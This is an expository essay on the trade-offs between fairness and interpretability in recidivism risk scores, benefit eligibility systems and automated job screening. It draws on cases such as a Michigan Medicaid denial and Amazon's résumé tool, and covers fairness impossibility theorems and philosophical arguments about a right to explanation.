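# Fairness and Interpretability in Recidivism Scoring, Benefit Eligibility and Job Applicant Screening

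## Fairness, interpretability and the three kinds of decision

Courts, welfare agencies and employers use automated systems to help decide who goes free before trial, who receives public benefits and who gets a job interview. People commonly want these systems to treat groups fairly, for instance men and women or citizens and foreigners, and want somebody to be able to understand how they work. These demands often support each other, since a readable tool is easier to check for bias. But sometimes a developer can make a tool fairer only by making it harder to understand, or easier to understand only by making it less fair. Deepak, Sanil and Jose argue in *On Fairness and Interpretability* that the priority varies by field, with fairness arguably first in job screening, policing and benefit eligibility.

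The conflict arises in ordinary tools. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) built a rule for assigning unemployed people in Switzerland to training courses, using official records from 2003. The rule was a short decision tree, a chart of questions about age, past earnings and whether the person held a degree. It left out sex and nationality but still assigned people of different sexes and nationalities to different courses, because age, earnings and education differ between these groups. On a scale from 0 (no link between group and course) to 1 (a complete link), the tree scored 0.27. When the researchers replaced each person's details with a rank within their own group, the score fell to 0.09 and expected time in work hardly changed.

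But the tree's cut-offs now meant little to a caseworker, because they were percentiles within a person's own group, such as the 33rd, rather than ages or salaries. The researchers could translate the cut-offs back into years and francs, but this required a separate tree for each of four groups: Swiss women, Swiss men, foreign women and foreign men. Two people of the same age and earnings but in different groups could then face different cut-offs. The adjusted version had already treated them differently, but the translation made this visible.

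*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same difficulty with recidivism scores, which predict reoffending: existing techniques for enforcing fairness generally need transformations that people cannot interpret. Keeping a fair model readable can also reduce its accuracy. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022) fixed the permitted gap between groups and found their readable trees about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models. However, the trees reached almost full equality between groups more consistently than the rival methods. The drawbacks were not ruinous in either study, but little can be inferred about any one court or agency from an average over benchmark datasets.

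### What the systems do and what a mistake costs

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a person whom the law presumes innocent will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many American courts give the judge a risk score. The Public Safety Assessment, which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and four states have adopted statewide, uses nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court appearances. It estimates the chance that the person will miss court, face a new arrest, or face a new arrest for a violent crime. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from the organisation that helps courts adopt the tool, stresses that the score does not recommend detention and that the judge always makes the final decision. *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* likewise warns against letting the score replace case-by-case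 judgement. A judge who follows a score that is too high jails a person who would have caused no trouble and has not been convicted. If the score is too low, the judge may release someone who goes on to harm another person.

Benefit agencies use automation for two jobs. One is working out who qualifies. In 2025 Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan, applied for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. According to NPR's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, the state's computer system did not register her disability, applied the wrong income formula and calculated that her income was too high. While she appealed, Noon, who takes eight medications a day, paid hundreds of dollars for prescriptions and saw her doctor less often. The state approved her in January, about four months after the denial. Deloitte, the consulting firm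 that runs the system, said it had found no anomalies causing routine denials to disabled people, and Michigan said it knew of no systemic problem.

The other job is looking for fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to assess requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An advance covers bills until the first regular payment arrives. DWP counted 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion, or roughly £570 each. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) explains that the model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. A mistaken flag can therefore delay an advance or lead to its refusal when the claimant has little other money. In October 2026 the department told a member of Parliament that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims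 directly for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Sending a request for an advance to an employee is a different step from opening an investigation.

In hiring, the typical system scores or ranks applications, and a recruiter then reads the ones near the top. The employer formally makes the decision, but an applicant ranked near the bottom may never reach a human reader or learn that a tool was involved. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) uses as a standard example of bias a tool that Amazon built between 2014 and 2017 to rate résumés for technical jobs from one to five. The tool was trained on ten years of the company's own hiring, mostly of men, and it treated the word "women's" as a predictor of rejection. Engineers removed the gendered terms, but the model still used other proxies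 for gender, and Amazon dropped the project. If many employers use the same screen, an applicant may lose many chances at a job for the same reason.

### Risk scores and entitlement calculations

Benefit administration involves two separate jobs, risk scoring and entitlement calculation. A risk score is a number that predicts a person's future or hidden behaviour, such as reoffending or benefit fraud. An entitlement calculation is not a prediction, but applies legal rules to a person's facts to decide whether a benefit is due and how much. Digital Government Hub quotes the consultancy McKinsey, which describes American eligibility systems as automated rules at their core, joined to case-management software. DWP treats entitlement to Universal Credit separately from the fraud check on an advance.

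This difference determines what counts as a mistake. If a defendant with a 30% risk of rearrest is not rearrested, that doesn't show the score was wrong, because seven in ten such people should avoid rearrest. A bad risk score shows up only when scores are compared with outcomes for many people. An entitlement calculation, however, has a right answer in each case. Medicaid is supposed to count only half the earnings of some people with disabilities, for example, and anyone with the rules and Noon's payslips could have redone the calculation.

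Some legal tests are hard to treat this way. New American work requirements for Medicaid exempt people who are "medically frail", which depends on whether a condition significantly impairs their ability to work or volunteer. Mello and Nagireddy, researchers quoted in Stanford FSI's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully*, caution that such judgements are riskier to hand to AI. States are still automating more eligibility work. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Florida's 2027 budget includes an AI system for checking eligibility for food aid.

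A right answer does not guarantee equal treatment either, because software that skips one legal category makes its mistakes among the people in that category. NPR reports that beneficiaries in Tennessee sued over a system that they said did not reliably test for several categories of disability, and a federal judge ruled in their favour in 2024.

A résumé rating counts as a prediction, though what it predicts is often unclear. Amazon's tool in effect predicted whom Amazon would have hired in the past, rather than who would do the job well.

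### Four ways to compare groups

A fairness measure is a number that compares how a system treats two groups. The comparisons that matter most in law involve protected groups. Members of a protected group share a trait, such as race, sex, age or nationality, and the law restricts unequal treatment based on that trait. Most disputes are about four measures.

- Flagging rate: the share of a group that the system flags or, in hiring, selects. Researchers call equality on this measure statistical parity.
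- False positive rate: among people who do not have the predicted outcome, the share whom the system wrongly flags.
- Precision: among people whom the system flags, the share who do have the outcome.
- Calibration: the property that a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group.

Different people have reason to care about different measures. A defendant who will not reoffend worries about the false positive rate. A judge who reads the score needs calibration, since otherwise "high risk" means different things for different groups. Employment lawyers start from selection rates. In law, disparate impact is when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. American regulators look for it with the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (*When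 Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, 2026). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers equal selection rates well suited to employment but hard to justify for recidivism, where the groups may really differ in the outcome.

An unequal flagging rate is therefore weak evidence of unfairness on its own. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports, citing the department's own analysis, that the British advances model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals. Whether that is unfair depends partly on how often the referrals are correct in each group.

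### Why the measures conflict

The remaining two quantities in the arithmetic are the base rate, which is the share of a group that has the outcome, and the detection rate, which is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flags. For example, a tool might predict reoffending in two groups of 100 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend (base rate) | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
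| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged correctly | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged wrongly | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Detection rate | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

A flag is equally trustworthy in both groups, and the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person in Group 1 who will not reoffend runs four times the risk of a wrong flag. Nobody has to put a prejudice into the tool for this to happen. It follows from an identity that Chouldechova uses, in which *p* is the base rate:

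FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × detection rate

The formula follows from counting flags. The share of the group correctly flagged is *p* times the detection rate. Multiplying by (1 − precision) / precision gives the share wrongly flagged, and dividing by 1 − *p* expresses that as a share of the people who do not reoffend. For Group 1 this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%, and for Group 2 it gives (20/80) × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5%. If precision and detection are equal across groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too.

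Suppose a court insists on equal false positive rates anyway. To lower Group 1's rate to 5% at the same precision, the tool could make only 2.5 wrong flags and 10 correct ones per hundred people, so it would miss 40 of the 50 reoffenders. The tool could instead flag more people in Group 2, until it had 16 wrong flags and 16 correct ones. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 20%, but only half the flags in Group 2 would be correct. Equal flagging rates would also make flags in Group 2 less reliable. If the tool flagged 35 people in each group, at least 15 of the flags in Group 2 would be wrong, because only 20 people there reoffend.

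This arithmetic underlies the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial recidivism score used in Broward County, Florida. The score's critics compared error rates, while its vendor compared precision.

The same conflict arises for scores on a continuous scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who do not. They proved that a score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, *p*. If people with the outcome average *y* and people without it average *x*, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p* in each group. When *x* and *y* are the same in both groups but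 *p* differs, this holds only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judges who assign probabilities as well as to software.

Even a perfect tool would flag the two groups at different rates, 50% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 2. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) credits Barocas and colleagues with the general result that, when base rates differ, no two of equal flagging rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together.

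In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) derive a fixed total of unfairness, which they call the unfairness budget, for any score that is calibrated over the population as a whole. The budget equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between a group's share of the people with the outcome and its share of the people without it. In the example above, Group 1 accounts for 50 of the 70 reoffenders and 50 of the other 130 people, which gives a budget of about 0.039. Roughly two-fifths of this is the gap in false positives. The rest comes from a difference the table does not show. Among people without a flag, 20% reoffend in Group 1 and 5% in Group 2, so "not flagged" means a different risk in each group. A developer can reduce the total by making the score more accurate, but at unchanged accuracy can only shift unfairness between these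 two differences. On benchmark data, Elzayn and Goldin found that many fairness fixes mostly swapped one violation for another, and that fixes that reduced accuracy tended to increase the budget.

There are partial ways around the conflict between fairness criteria. Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a calibrated score can sometimes feed a yes-or-no decision with equal error rates, if the designer enforces the two properties at separate stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people's behavior is fixed and finds that equal error rates and equal precision can coexist when people respond to the rule. People can respond only to a rule they know something about, so this approach suits a published points table better than a secret score.

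Darapaneni and colleagues base the choice of fairness measure on how the tool is used. They suggest equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended, and perhaps equal rates of missed cases for a screen that only triggers a second look. They illustrate the trade-off with a simulated population whose two groups have base rates of 50% and 30%. Using separate cut-offs equalizes the false positive rates but lowers precision in the second group from 68.5% to 53.9%.

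They also warn that the recorded outcome may be skewed, since rearrest measures policing as well as offending. Hiring records have a worse gap, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed and so cannot count its false rejections. This is one practical reason to compare selection rates in hiring.

The conflict mostly does not arise in entitlement calculations. When the law gives a right answer and the software calculates it correctly, the result is the same as with perfect prediction. In every group, everyone eligible gets paid and nobody ineligible does. Approval rates may still differ between groups because their circumstances differ. But an agency can work to remove errors without ever having to trade one group's errors against another's.

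### Four meanings of interpretability

Interpretability is as slippery a word as fairness, and people use it for at least four things.

An interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a points table or a short decision tree. Jo and colleagues measure this by counting the parameters a model needs to classify one new case. They count the nodes of a tree, or all the connections in a neural network. A model with few parameters is still hard to interpret if its inputs mean nothing to the reader, as with the Swiss tree. This kind of interpretability helps people who work with the model directly, especially the judge who weighs a score and the defence lawyer who wants to recalculate it.

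An after-the-fact explanation uses a separate calculation to account for a model's decision, typically because the model itself is too complex to read. Common forms rank the inputs by importance or chart how the output changes as one input varies. These explanations help developers and office staff find faults, but they may not match what the model did, so a person who relies on one needs an independent reason to believe it.

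Disclosure means making a system's existence, inputs, code or test results available to the people affected, to auditors or to the public. It is independent of readability, since a firm can keep a simple points table secret and a government can publish a neural network that nobody can follow. The Public Safety Assessment is both readable and disclosed, with a short table that anyone may look up. Britain describes its fraud model in a public record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, whereas Axios reports that many American vendors treat the workings of their products as proprietary. Disclosure chiefly serves auditors, researchers, journalists and legislators. In one respect it matters more for fairness than readability does, because a statistician can fill in every line of the table above from flags, outcomes and group membership without seeing the model. The member of Parliament who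 questioned the British department in 2026 asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, but the answer contained none.

Finally, an institution can give people reasons why their claim failed or their application was rejected. These reasons serve the person affected and whoever hears the appeal. The European Union's AI Act, as Darapaneni and colleagues summarise it, treats this separately from the needs of the institution using the system. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output, while Article 86 gives affected people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision.

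Noon's denial notice cited her income and stated that she was not disabled. Both reasons were wrong, but they were specific enough for her lawyer to dispute with documents. A person with a high risk score can use documents to correct a mistaken entry in their criminal record, but not to prove what they will do next year.

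## The proposal to put fairness first, and the arguments on each side

In a 2021 position paper, Deepak and colleagues suggested that interpretability may matter most in robotics and human-computer interaction, and fairness in job screening, policing and benefit eligibility. They made the suggestion tentatively, in three sentences, without arguing for it. A plausible reason, though the paper doesn't give one, is that someone who works beside a robot mainly needs to know what it will do next, whereas a benefit office distributes something to which many people have an equal claim. The suggestion covers policing but not the recidivism scores that courts use, which the paper mentions only in its introduction. Sending a patrol to a street is a different decision from keeping a defendant in jail, so giving fairness priority in bail decisions needs a separate argument.

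Most of the paper is about how the two values differ and how designers might combine them. Deepak and colleagues list six differences, and scope matters most for deciding which value should come first. Fairness across groups is a property of a whole set of decisions, so nobody can tell from one rejection whether an employer treats men and women alike. A single decision can be interpretable or not, depending on the reader as well as the model. Fairness also constrains who gets what, while an institution can explain a decision perfectly without changing it.

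One of the paper's two frameworks, "interpretability for fairness", uses explanations to show how a decision relates to fairness. For example, an applicant might learn from an ordinary explanation that she ranked low because she had little recent experience. She might learn from a fairness explanation that the employer required the tool to shortlist men and women at similar rates, and how her application fared under that requirement.

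Deepak and colleagues also give an ordered rule for designers who want both values. If a system can be both fair and interpretable, it should be. If it cannot, the designer should keep fairness and tell the person how the decision serves the institution's stated fairness values. The order is lexical, so taken literally, no gain in interpretability can justify any loss of fairness. An agency would have to choose an uninterpretable model with no gap between groups over a points table with a gap of one percentage point. It could soften the rule by treating small gaps as fair, but the outcome would then depend heavily on what it counted as small.

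Deepak and colleagues expect a higher rate of appeals, which seems likely because someone told only about fairness values may not understand the decision in their own case. But the fallback gives an appellant little information to use in an appeal. Marie Noon could dispute her Medicaid denial because the notice gave specific reasons. A notice about equal treatment of disabled and non-disabled applicants would have given her nothing to correct.

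### Arguments for putting fairness first

The simplest argument is that an explanation leaves a wrongful denial in place. A claimant who learns why the software refused her still has no money until somebody reverses the decision. Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, call this danger the "transparency fallacy", an illusion of remedy in place of substantive help. They add that individual rights in privacy law have historically burdened ordinary people unreasonably. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* they fear that the search for a right to an explanation in European data protection law is at best a distraction. They see more promise in other parts of that law, including impact assessments and certification, which require organisations to do the work.

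Vredenburgh (2022) accepts in *The Right to Explanation* that an explanation cannot overturn a benefit denial without an appeals process. But an appeals process is equally useless to people who do not know whether to appeal. In Indiana, a pilot programme to automate welfare eligibility sent denial notices that cited "failure to cooperate", a reason too vague to act on. State senator Vi Simpson complained that claimants used to be able to call a caseworker to find out which document or signature was missing, but now had nobody to call.

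Vredenburgh would relieve the burden on individuals by giving them free experts and advocates, much as criminal courts provide legal aid. This answers Edwards and Veale's objection only if somebody pays for the advocates. Fixing an unfair system also protects people who never complain, which is an advantage when many claimants are ill, busy or afraid of the agency.

Another argument is that discrimination is a pattern across many decisions, which a single explanation rarely reveals. Suppose a screening tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, and every rejected applicant receives a letter that accurately cites a gap in recent employment. Only the totals show that women's selection rate is two-thirds of men's, below the four-fifths that American regulators look for. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, disputes the importance of the "black box problem" in general. According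 to Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Krishnan holds that the distribution of outcomes is enough to identify bias, and that developers can reduce it without making the model explainable.

A hiring case that Vredenburgh discusses seems at first to support this. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill service jobs he was qualified for. All the applications included personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. No employer explained the rejections, but what the friend said was enough for Behm's father to file a discrimination complaint with the federal employment regulator.

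But the father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most applicants in Behm's position would have complained. If an applicant learns that a poor credit score cost her a job, she probably won't know that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. To challenge the decision, she needs the employer's reason for using the score. Totals also cannot show which applicants should have got through. Buijsman adds that people sometimes accept all the facts in a decision but dispute the reasoning, which they can do only if they know it.

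American discrimination law uses both kinds of information in sequence. A troubling statistical pattern comes first, and the employer must then justify the practice. This procedure resembles the order that Deepak and colleagues propose, except that the law requires the justification.

People affected by these systems also often cannot go elsewhere. A borrower who dislikes one bank's software can try another bank, but a defendant cannot choose another court and a claimant usually has only one welfare agency. An explanation that would help a customer shop around is therefore less useful to them, and the quality of the decision matters more. But Vredenburgh uses the same fact to argue for explanation. Her argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people cannot avoid, including those that distribute goods too important to give up. People who cannot leave such an institution need to know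 its rules so that they can follow them and correct its mistakes. The lack of alternatives therefore makes both fairness and explanation more urgent, but it does not show which should come first.

Another argument for putting fairness first is that vendors will supply some explanations without any law, because explanations can raise trust and trust helps to sell software. Vendors have less to gain from discovering that their product disadvantages older applicants, so a regulator with limited staff might concentrate on fairness.

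This is reasonable as far as incentives go, but the market may produce the wrong explanations. Because the vendor's customer is the employer or agency, the vendor has reason to reassure that institution and little reason to help a rejected applicant dispute the result. Vredenburgh discusses the related worry that a simplified account of a complex system may be a "pseudo-explanation", which gives people an illusion of understanding and leaves more room for unfair decisions.

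### Arguments for putting reasons first

The main argument against putting fairness first is that people need to know the reasons for decisions so they can contest errors and plan their lives. In Vredenburgh's version, a right must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which combines a say in what the rules are, the ability to plan around them, and the ability to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. In Kafka's novel *The Trial*, Josef K. has none of these, because he never learns the charge or the rules of the court. A city that treated everybody this way could wrong them all even if its arrest rates were identical for men and women, or for citizens and foreigners.

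Vredenburgh argues that to challenge a decision or influence a rule, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. To plan, they need to know what generally produces the result that the rule rewards, such as which habits help borrowers repay loans. A high-level description is often enough, and Vredenburgh does not ask institutions to publish every step of a model's calculation. In Australia, once campaigners had publicised how the government's software estimated welfare debts, people could correct mistakes without an explanation of their own case. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) raises a similar concern about opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions, which Buijsman summarises as a threat to people's ability to shape their lives according to their own goals.

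How strict the duty should be depends on the decision. Vredenburgh asks first whether the stakes are high, and then whether the institution is distributing harms, entitlements, or advantages that people compete for. For high-stakes harms and entitlements, the right rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply. For competitive advantages, more abstract explanations are acceptable as long as everyone is equally well placed to use them. Jail and public benefits would fall under the strict duty, and most jobs under the looser one. Deepak and colleagues put fairness first in benefit eligibility, but by this test benefit eligibility is one of the fields where an agency has the least freedom to withhold reasons.

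Vredenburgh is less strict about hiring partly because one employer's decision on one application has lower stakes than, for example, a credit decision. American credit law accordingly requires lenders to give the principal reasons for every adverse decision, while discrimination law requires a justification only after there is evidence of discrimination. This contrast is less convincing if many employers use the same screening software, because the stakes of a low ranking then seem closer to those of a credit score.

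Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a general right to an explanation. They argue that a right to most kinds of explanation would be superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to secure what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Such cases may be more common in entitlement calculations, which can go wrong for one person in a way that comparing groups would not reveal. The claimant may be the only one who knows that the agency recorded her earnings or disability wrongly.

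Cordasco and Véliz make a narrower objection in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. An explanation that helps people defend their interests must be true to how the decision was made and open to independent checking. They argue that these requirements conflict with accuracy when a decision-maker has to discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance. Hiring is plausibly such a case. Human decision-makers face the same conflict, since an experienced manager's judgement may be better than any explanation the manager can give of it. Cordasco and Véliz conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, and that when people are owed a full explanation, the reasons are legality, fairness and trust. If they are right, explanation in hiring is often a means to fairness, which fits Deepak and colleagues' proposal to put fairness first. Their objection is much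 weaker against explaining a benefit rule that legislators have already written.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* that whoever decides on a loan or a parole request owes the person "duties of consideration", some about knowledge and belief and others about action. Decision-makers who use automated systems sometimes violate these duties, and this counts heavily against opaque systems. For example, a parole board that relies on a score it cannot assess may not know whether the score reflects anything about the prisoner that ought to count, even if error rates are equal across groups.

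A defender of fairness first can reply that a large reduction in wrongful detention might outweigh even a heavy consideration. The argument also supports some kinds of interpretability better than others. Because the duty falls on the board, the board needs a system it can assess, and an explanatory letter to the prisoner does not meet that need.

Another argument is that a system's fairness is only asserted if nobody can check it. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that the public must be able to know about governing power and challenge it if necessary, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. The best reply is that outsiders with the right records can check group fairness without reading the model. Buijsman describes proposals under which institutions would publish a system's goals, performance, biases and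 human oversight without explaining its inner workings. This would let people object to the system as a whole, but it would not help them much in challenging a single decision. The argument therefore defeats claims of fairness that outsiders cannot check, but it does not show that every fair model must be readable. It also suggests adding to the ordered rule that an institution that gives up ordinary explanations for the sake of fairness should publish the results of its fairness tests.

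The last difficulty is that "fairness" refers to several measures that can conflict. Under the fallback, a court that used the tool in the earlier table could truthfully tell a wrongly flagged member of Group 1 that it values equal precision and that a flag means the same in either group. But someone like him in Group 2 was only a quarter as likely to be wrongly flagged.

Deepak and colleagues can answer that their rule at least makes the institution state its fairness values, so that people can argue about them. A rule that put interpretability first would face the same problem. Still, somebody has to choose a measure of fairness before fairness can take priority. The people affected can contribute to that choice only if they know the options and the reasons for each, so some explanation has to come before anyone can apply the rule.

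### When the two values really conflict

The ordered rule reaches its second step only if a system cannot be both fair and interpretable, and this is harder to establish than it sounds. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, examines the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability. Let *H* be all the models a developer could use. Within *H*, let *A* be the models that are accurate enough:

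*A* = all models *h* in *H* with loss(*h*) ≤ lowest possible loss + ε

The loss measures prediction error, and ε is the extra error the developer will accept. Let *F* be the models that meet a chosen fairness measure and *I* the models that count as interpretable. Requiring fairness reduces accuracy only if *A* and *F* have no model in common, and the same is true of interpretability for *A* and *I*. Fazelpour warns against assuming in advance that either requirement will reduce accuracy, because models with almost the same accuracy can differ greatly in fairness and interpretability.

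Under the ordered rule, an institution may give up ordinary interpretability only when no model belongs to *A*, *F* and *I* together. Whether such a model exists depends on how fairness and interpretability are defined, and on ε. An agency willing to accept the lower accuracy of Jo and colleagues' readable trees might have no conflict, while one that insisted on the last few points of accuracy might. Experts disagree about how often a conflict is likely. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, while Kleinberg and Mullainathan have proved that, for certain simple scoring rules, a more complex rule can always improve both accuracy and equity. An institution that prefers its existing complex model has an incentive to stop looking early for one that meets all three conditions, so it should have to show what alternatives it tried.

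Fazelpour mainly argues that even a genuine formal trade-off does not by itself show that the underlying values conflict, because the measures may not capture what people care about. For example, if "child at risk" or "likely reoffender" is recorded less accurately for one group, an apparent choice between accuracy and fairness may come from bad data, and better data could improve both. Similarly, people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as safety or public accountability. If a readable model does not serve that purpose, there is little reason to give anything up for it.

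A model is also usually only one part of a decision process. Buijsman cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters evaluated 44 job candidates using an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. The group with the more accurate system spent less time on the task and made fewer clicks, apparently because they relied more on the software. A developer who gave up interpretability for those ten percentage points of accuracy could therefore have ended up with worse hiring decisions as well.

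Real conflicts can remain after an institution has improved its measures and studied how its staff use the tool. Fazelpour accepts this and notes that a wider view reveals new tensions. The argument still rules out moving directly from a formula to a ranking of values.

Buijsman offers a way to avoid some of the remaining conflicts. An institution needs to explain its decisions, but it can sometimes do so without explaining the AI that helped. This works if a human decides on grounds they can state without referring to the AI's output, but not if the output is nearly the decision itself and the human merely checks it. A tool that finds missing documents in a benefit file could pass this test. A résumé ranking that determines which applications a recruiter reads probably could not, and a risk score would be doubtful if judges routinely followed it.

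### Features of a decision that could change the order

Many of these arguments are stronger for some decisions than for others. Five features seem to matter most: whether the system predicts an outcome or applies a rule, whether the person can go elsewhere, whether there is an appeal, whether the harm is reversible, and whether anyone observes the true outcome.

Whether a system makes a prediction or applies a rule matters most, because it affects whether fairness and interpretability conflict at all. When the law fixes the criteria, a complete explanation is the rule with the person's facts filled in. Giving that explanation doesn't reduce accuracy or disadvantage any other group, so an agency has little excuse for choosing between fairness and explanation when it calculates an entitlement. The case for putting fairness first is stronger for predictions, because a more readable model may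 be less accurate or less fair.

Whether people can go elsewhere mainly affects how demanding both standards should be. People with alternatives can use an explanation to choose among their options, and an institution that treats them badly may lose them. Defendants and benefit claimants have neither protection. How useful an explanation is to them depends on the next feature, whether they can appeal.

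Specific reasons can lead to a remedy if an official can reverse the decision, as they did for Noon. Otherwise, they mostly help with the next attempt, and the person depends on the system having been fair in the first place. Rejected job applicants are usually closer to the second situation. They may be able to complain to a regulator or sue, but they rarely have a routine way to get an employer to reconsider.

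Protection has to come earlier when a wrong decision is harder to reverse. No court can give back weeks spent in jail. An agency can pay money it wrongly withheld, but a patient like Noon may put off care while she waits. An explanation given after the decision can't prevent these harms, which is a reason to test a system for fairness before using it. It is a weaker reason to give up an interpretable model, since a judge can use one to spot a mistake before ordering detention.

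Finally, most fairness measures require somebody to observe the true outcome. Courts can learn whether released defendants return, but not whether jailed defendants would have returned. A welfare agency that investigates only flagged claims can calculate how many flags were correct, but not its false positive rate, because it does not know how many of the other claims were honest. Employers do not learn how the applicants they reject would have performed. In each case the institution can promise fairness on a measure it cannot calculate. Reading the model is then one of the few checks left, as when Amazon's engineers found that their tool penalised the word "women's". Missing outcomes therefore weaken the case for putting fairness first in the predictive decisions where it otherwise looks strongest.

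## Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem on simple scoring rules

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, accept that readable models are easier to check for bias. But they prove that for every rule in a broad class of simple rules, there is a more complex rule that selects better candidates and more of them from a disadvantaged group. A designer who chose the simple rule would then give up fairness as well as accuracy. This would strengthen the case for putting fairness first, but how much depends on the assumptions behind the proof.

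### The model

An institution ranks applicants and admits a fixed share of them, *r*. Admission could mean a job, a loan, a college place or release on bail. Each applicant has a list of yes-or-no features, *x*, and belongs to either an advantaged group, A, or a disadvantaged group, D.

A function *f*(*x*) gives each applicant's true merit, which is whatever the institution wants to select for. At a bail hearing, merit might be the defendant's chance of returning to court without a new arrest. Merit depends only on the features, so applicants from groups A and D with the same features have the same merit.

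D's disadvantage is that fewer of its members have the features that produce high merit. Let μ(*x*, A) be the share of all applicants who belong to A and have features *x*, and μ(*x*, D) the same for D. The disadvantage condition is:

if *f*(*x*) > *f*(*x*′), then μ(*x*, A) / μ(*x*, D) > μ(*x*′, A) / μ(*x*′, D)

In words, the ratio of A applicants to D applicants rises with every increase in merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan also assume that each group has members with every combination of features.

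A simple rule sorts applicants into cells and gives everyone in a cell the same score, the average merit of the people in it. Each cell fixes the values of some features and leaves the others open. For example, a cell might contain everyone with a degree and at least five years' experience, whatever their other features. Short decision trees work this way, since each path through the tree fixes the answers to a few questions, and so do rules that use only a few features. At least one cell must contain people of different merit, because otherwise the rule would lose nothing by being simple. The institution admits people from the highest-scoring cell downwards until it has filled its places.

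Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule on two measures. Efficiency is the average merit of the people admitted, and equity is the share of them who belong to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it does at least as well on both measures at every admission rate, and better on both for at least one rate. Even an institution that cares only about merit, or only about D's share, then has no reason on these two measures to prefer the other rule.

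### Two results and an example

The main result is that every simple rule can be strictly improved. The other result is that if a rule ignores group membership and puts people of different merit in the same cell, splitting each such cell by group raises efficiency and lowers equity. An institution that knew everyone's true merit would gain no efficiency from knowing their group, but once it uses a simple rule, it has an incentive to use group membership against group D.

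Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose the college has 30 places and 100 applicants, 50 from group A and 50 from group D. A strong essay is worth 1, a weak one is worth 0, and nothing else matters. In A, 30 applicants (60%) have strong essays and 20 have weak ones. In D, 15 (30%) have strong essays and 35 have weak ones.

| Rule | Average merit of those admitted | Share from D |
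|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 0.45 | 50% |
| Admit D applicants with strong essays first, then treat everyone else alike | 0.68 | 71% |
| Ignore essays but rank by group | 0.60 | 0% |
| Rank everyone by essay | 1.00 | 33% |

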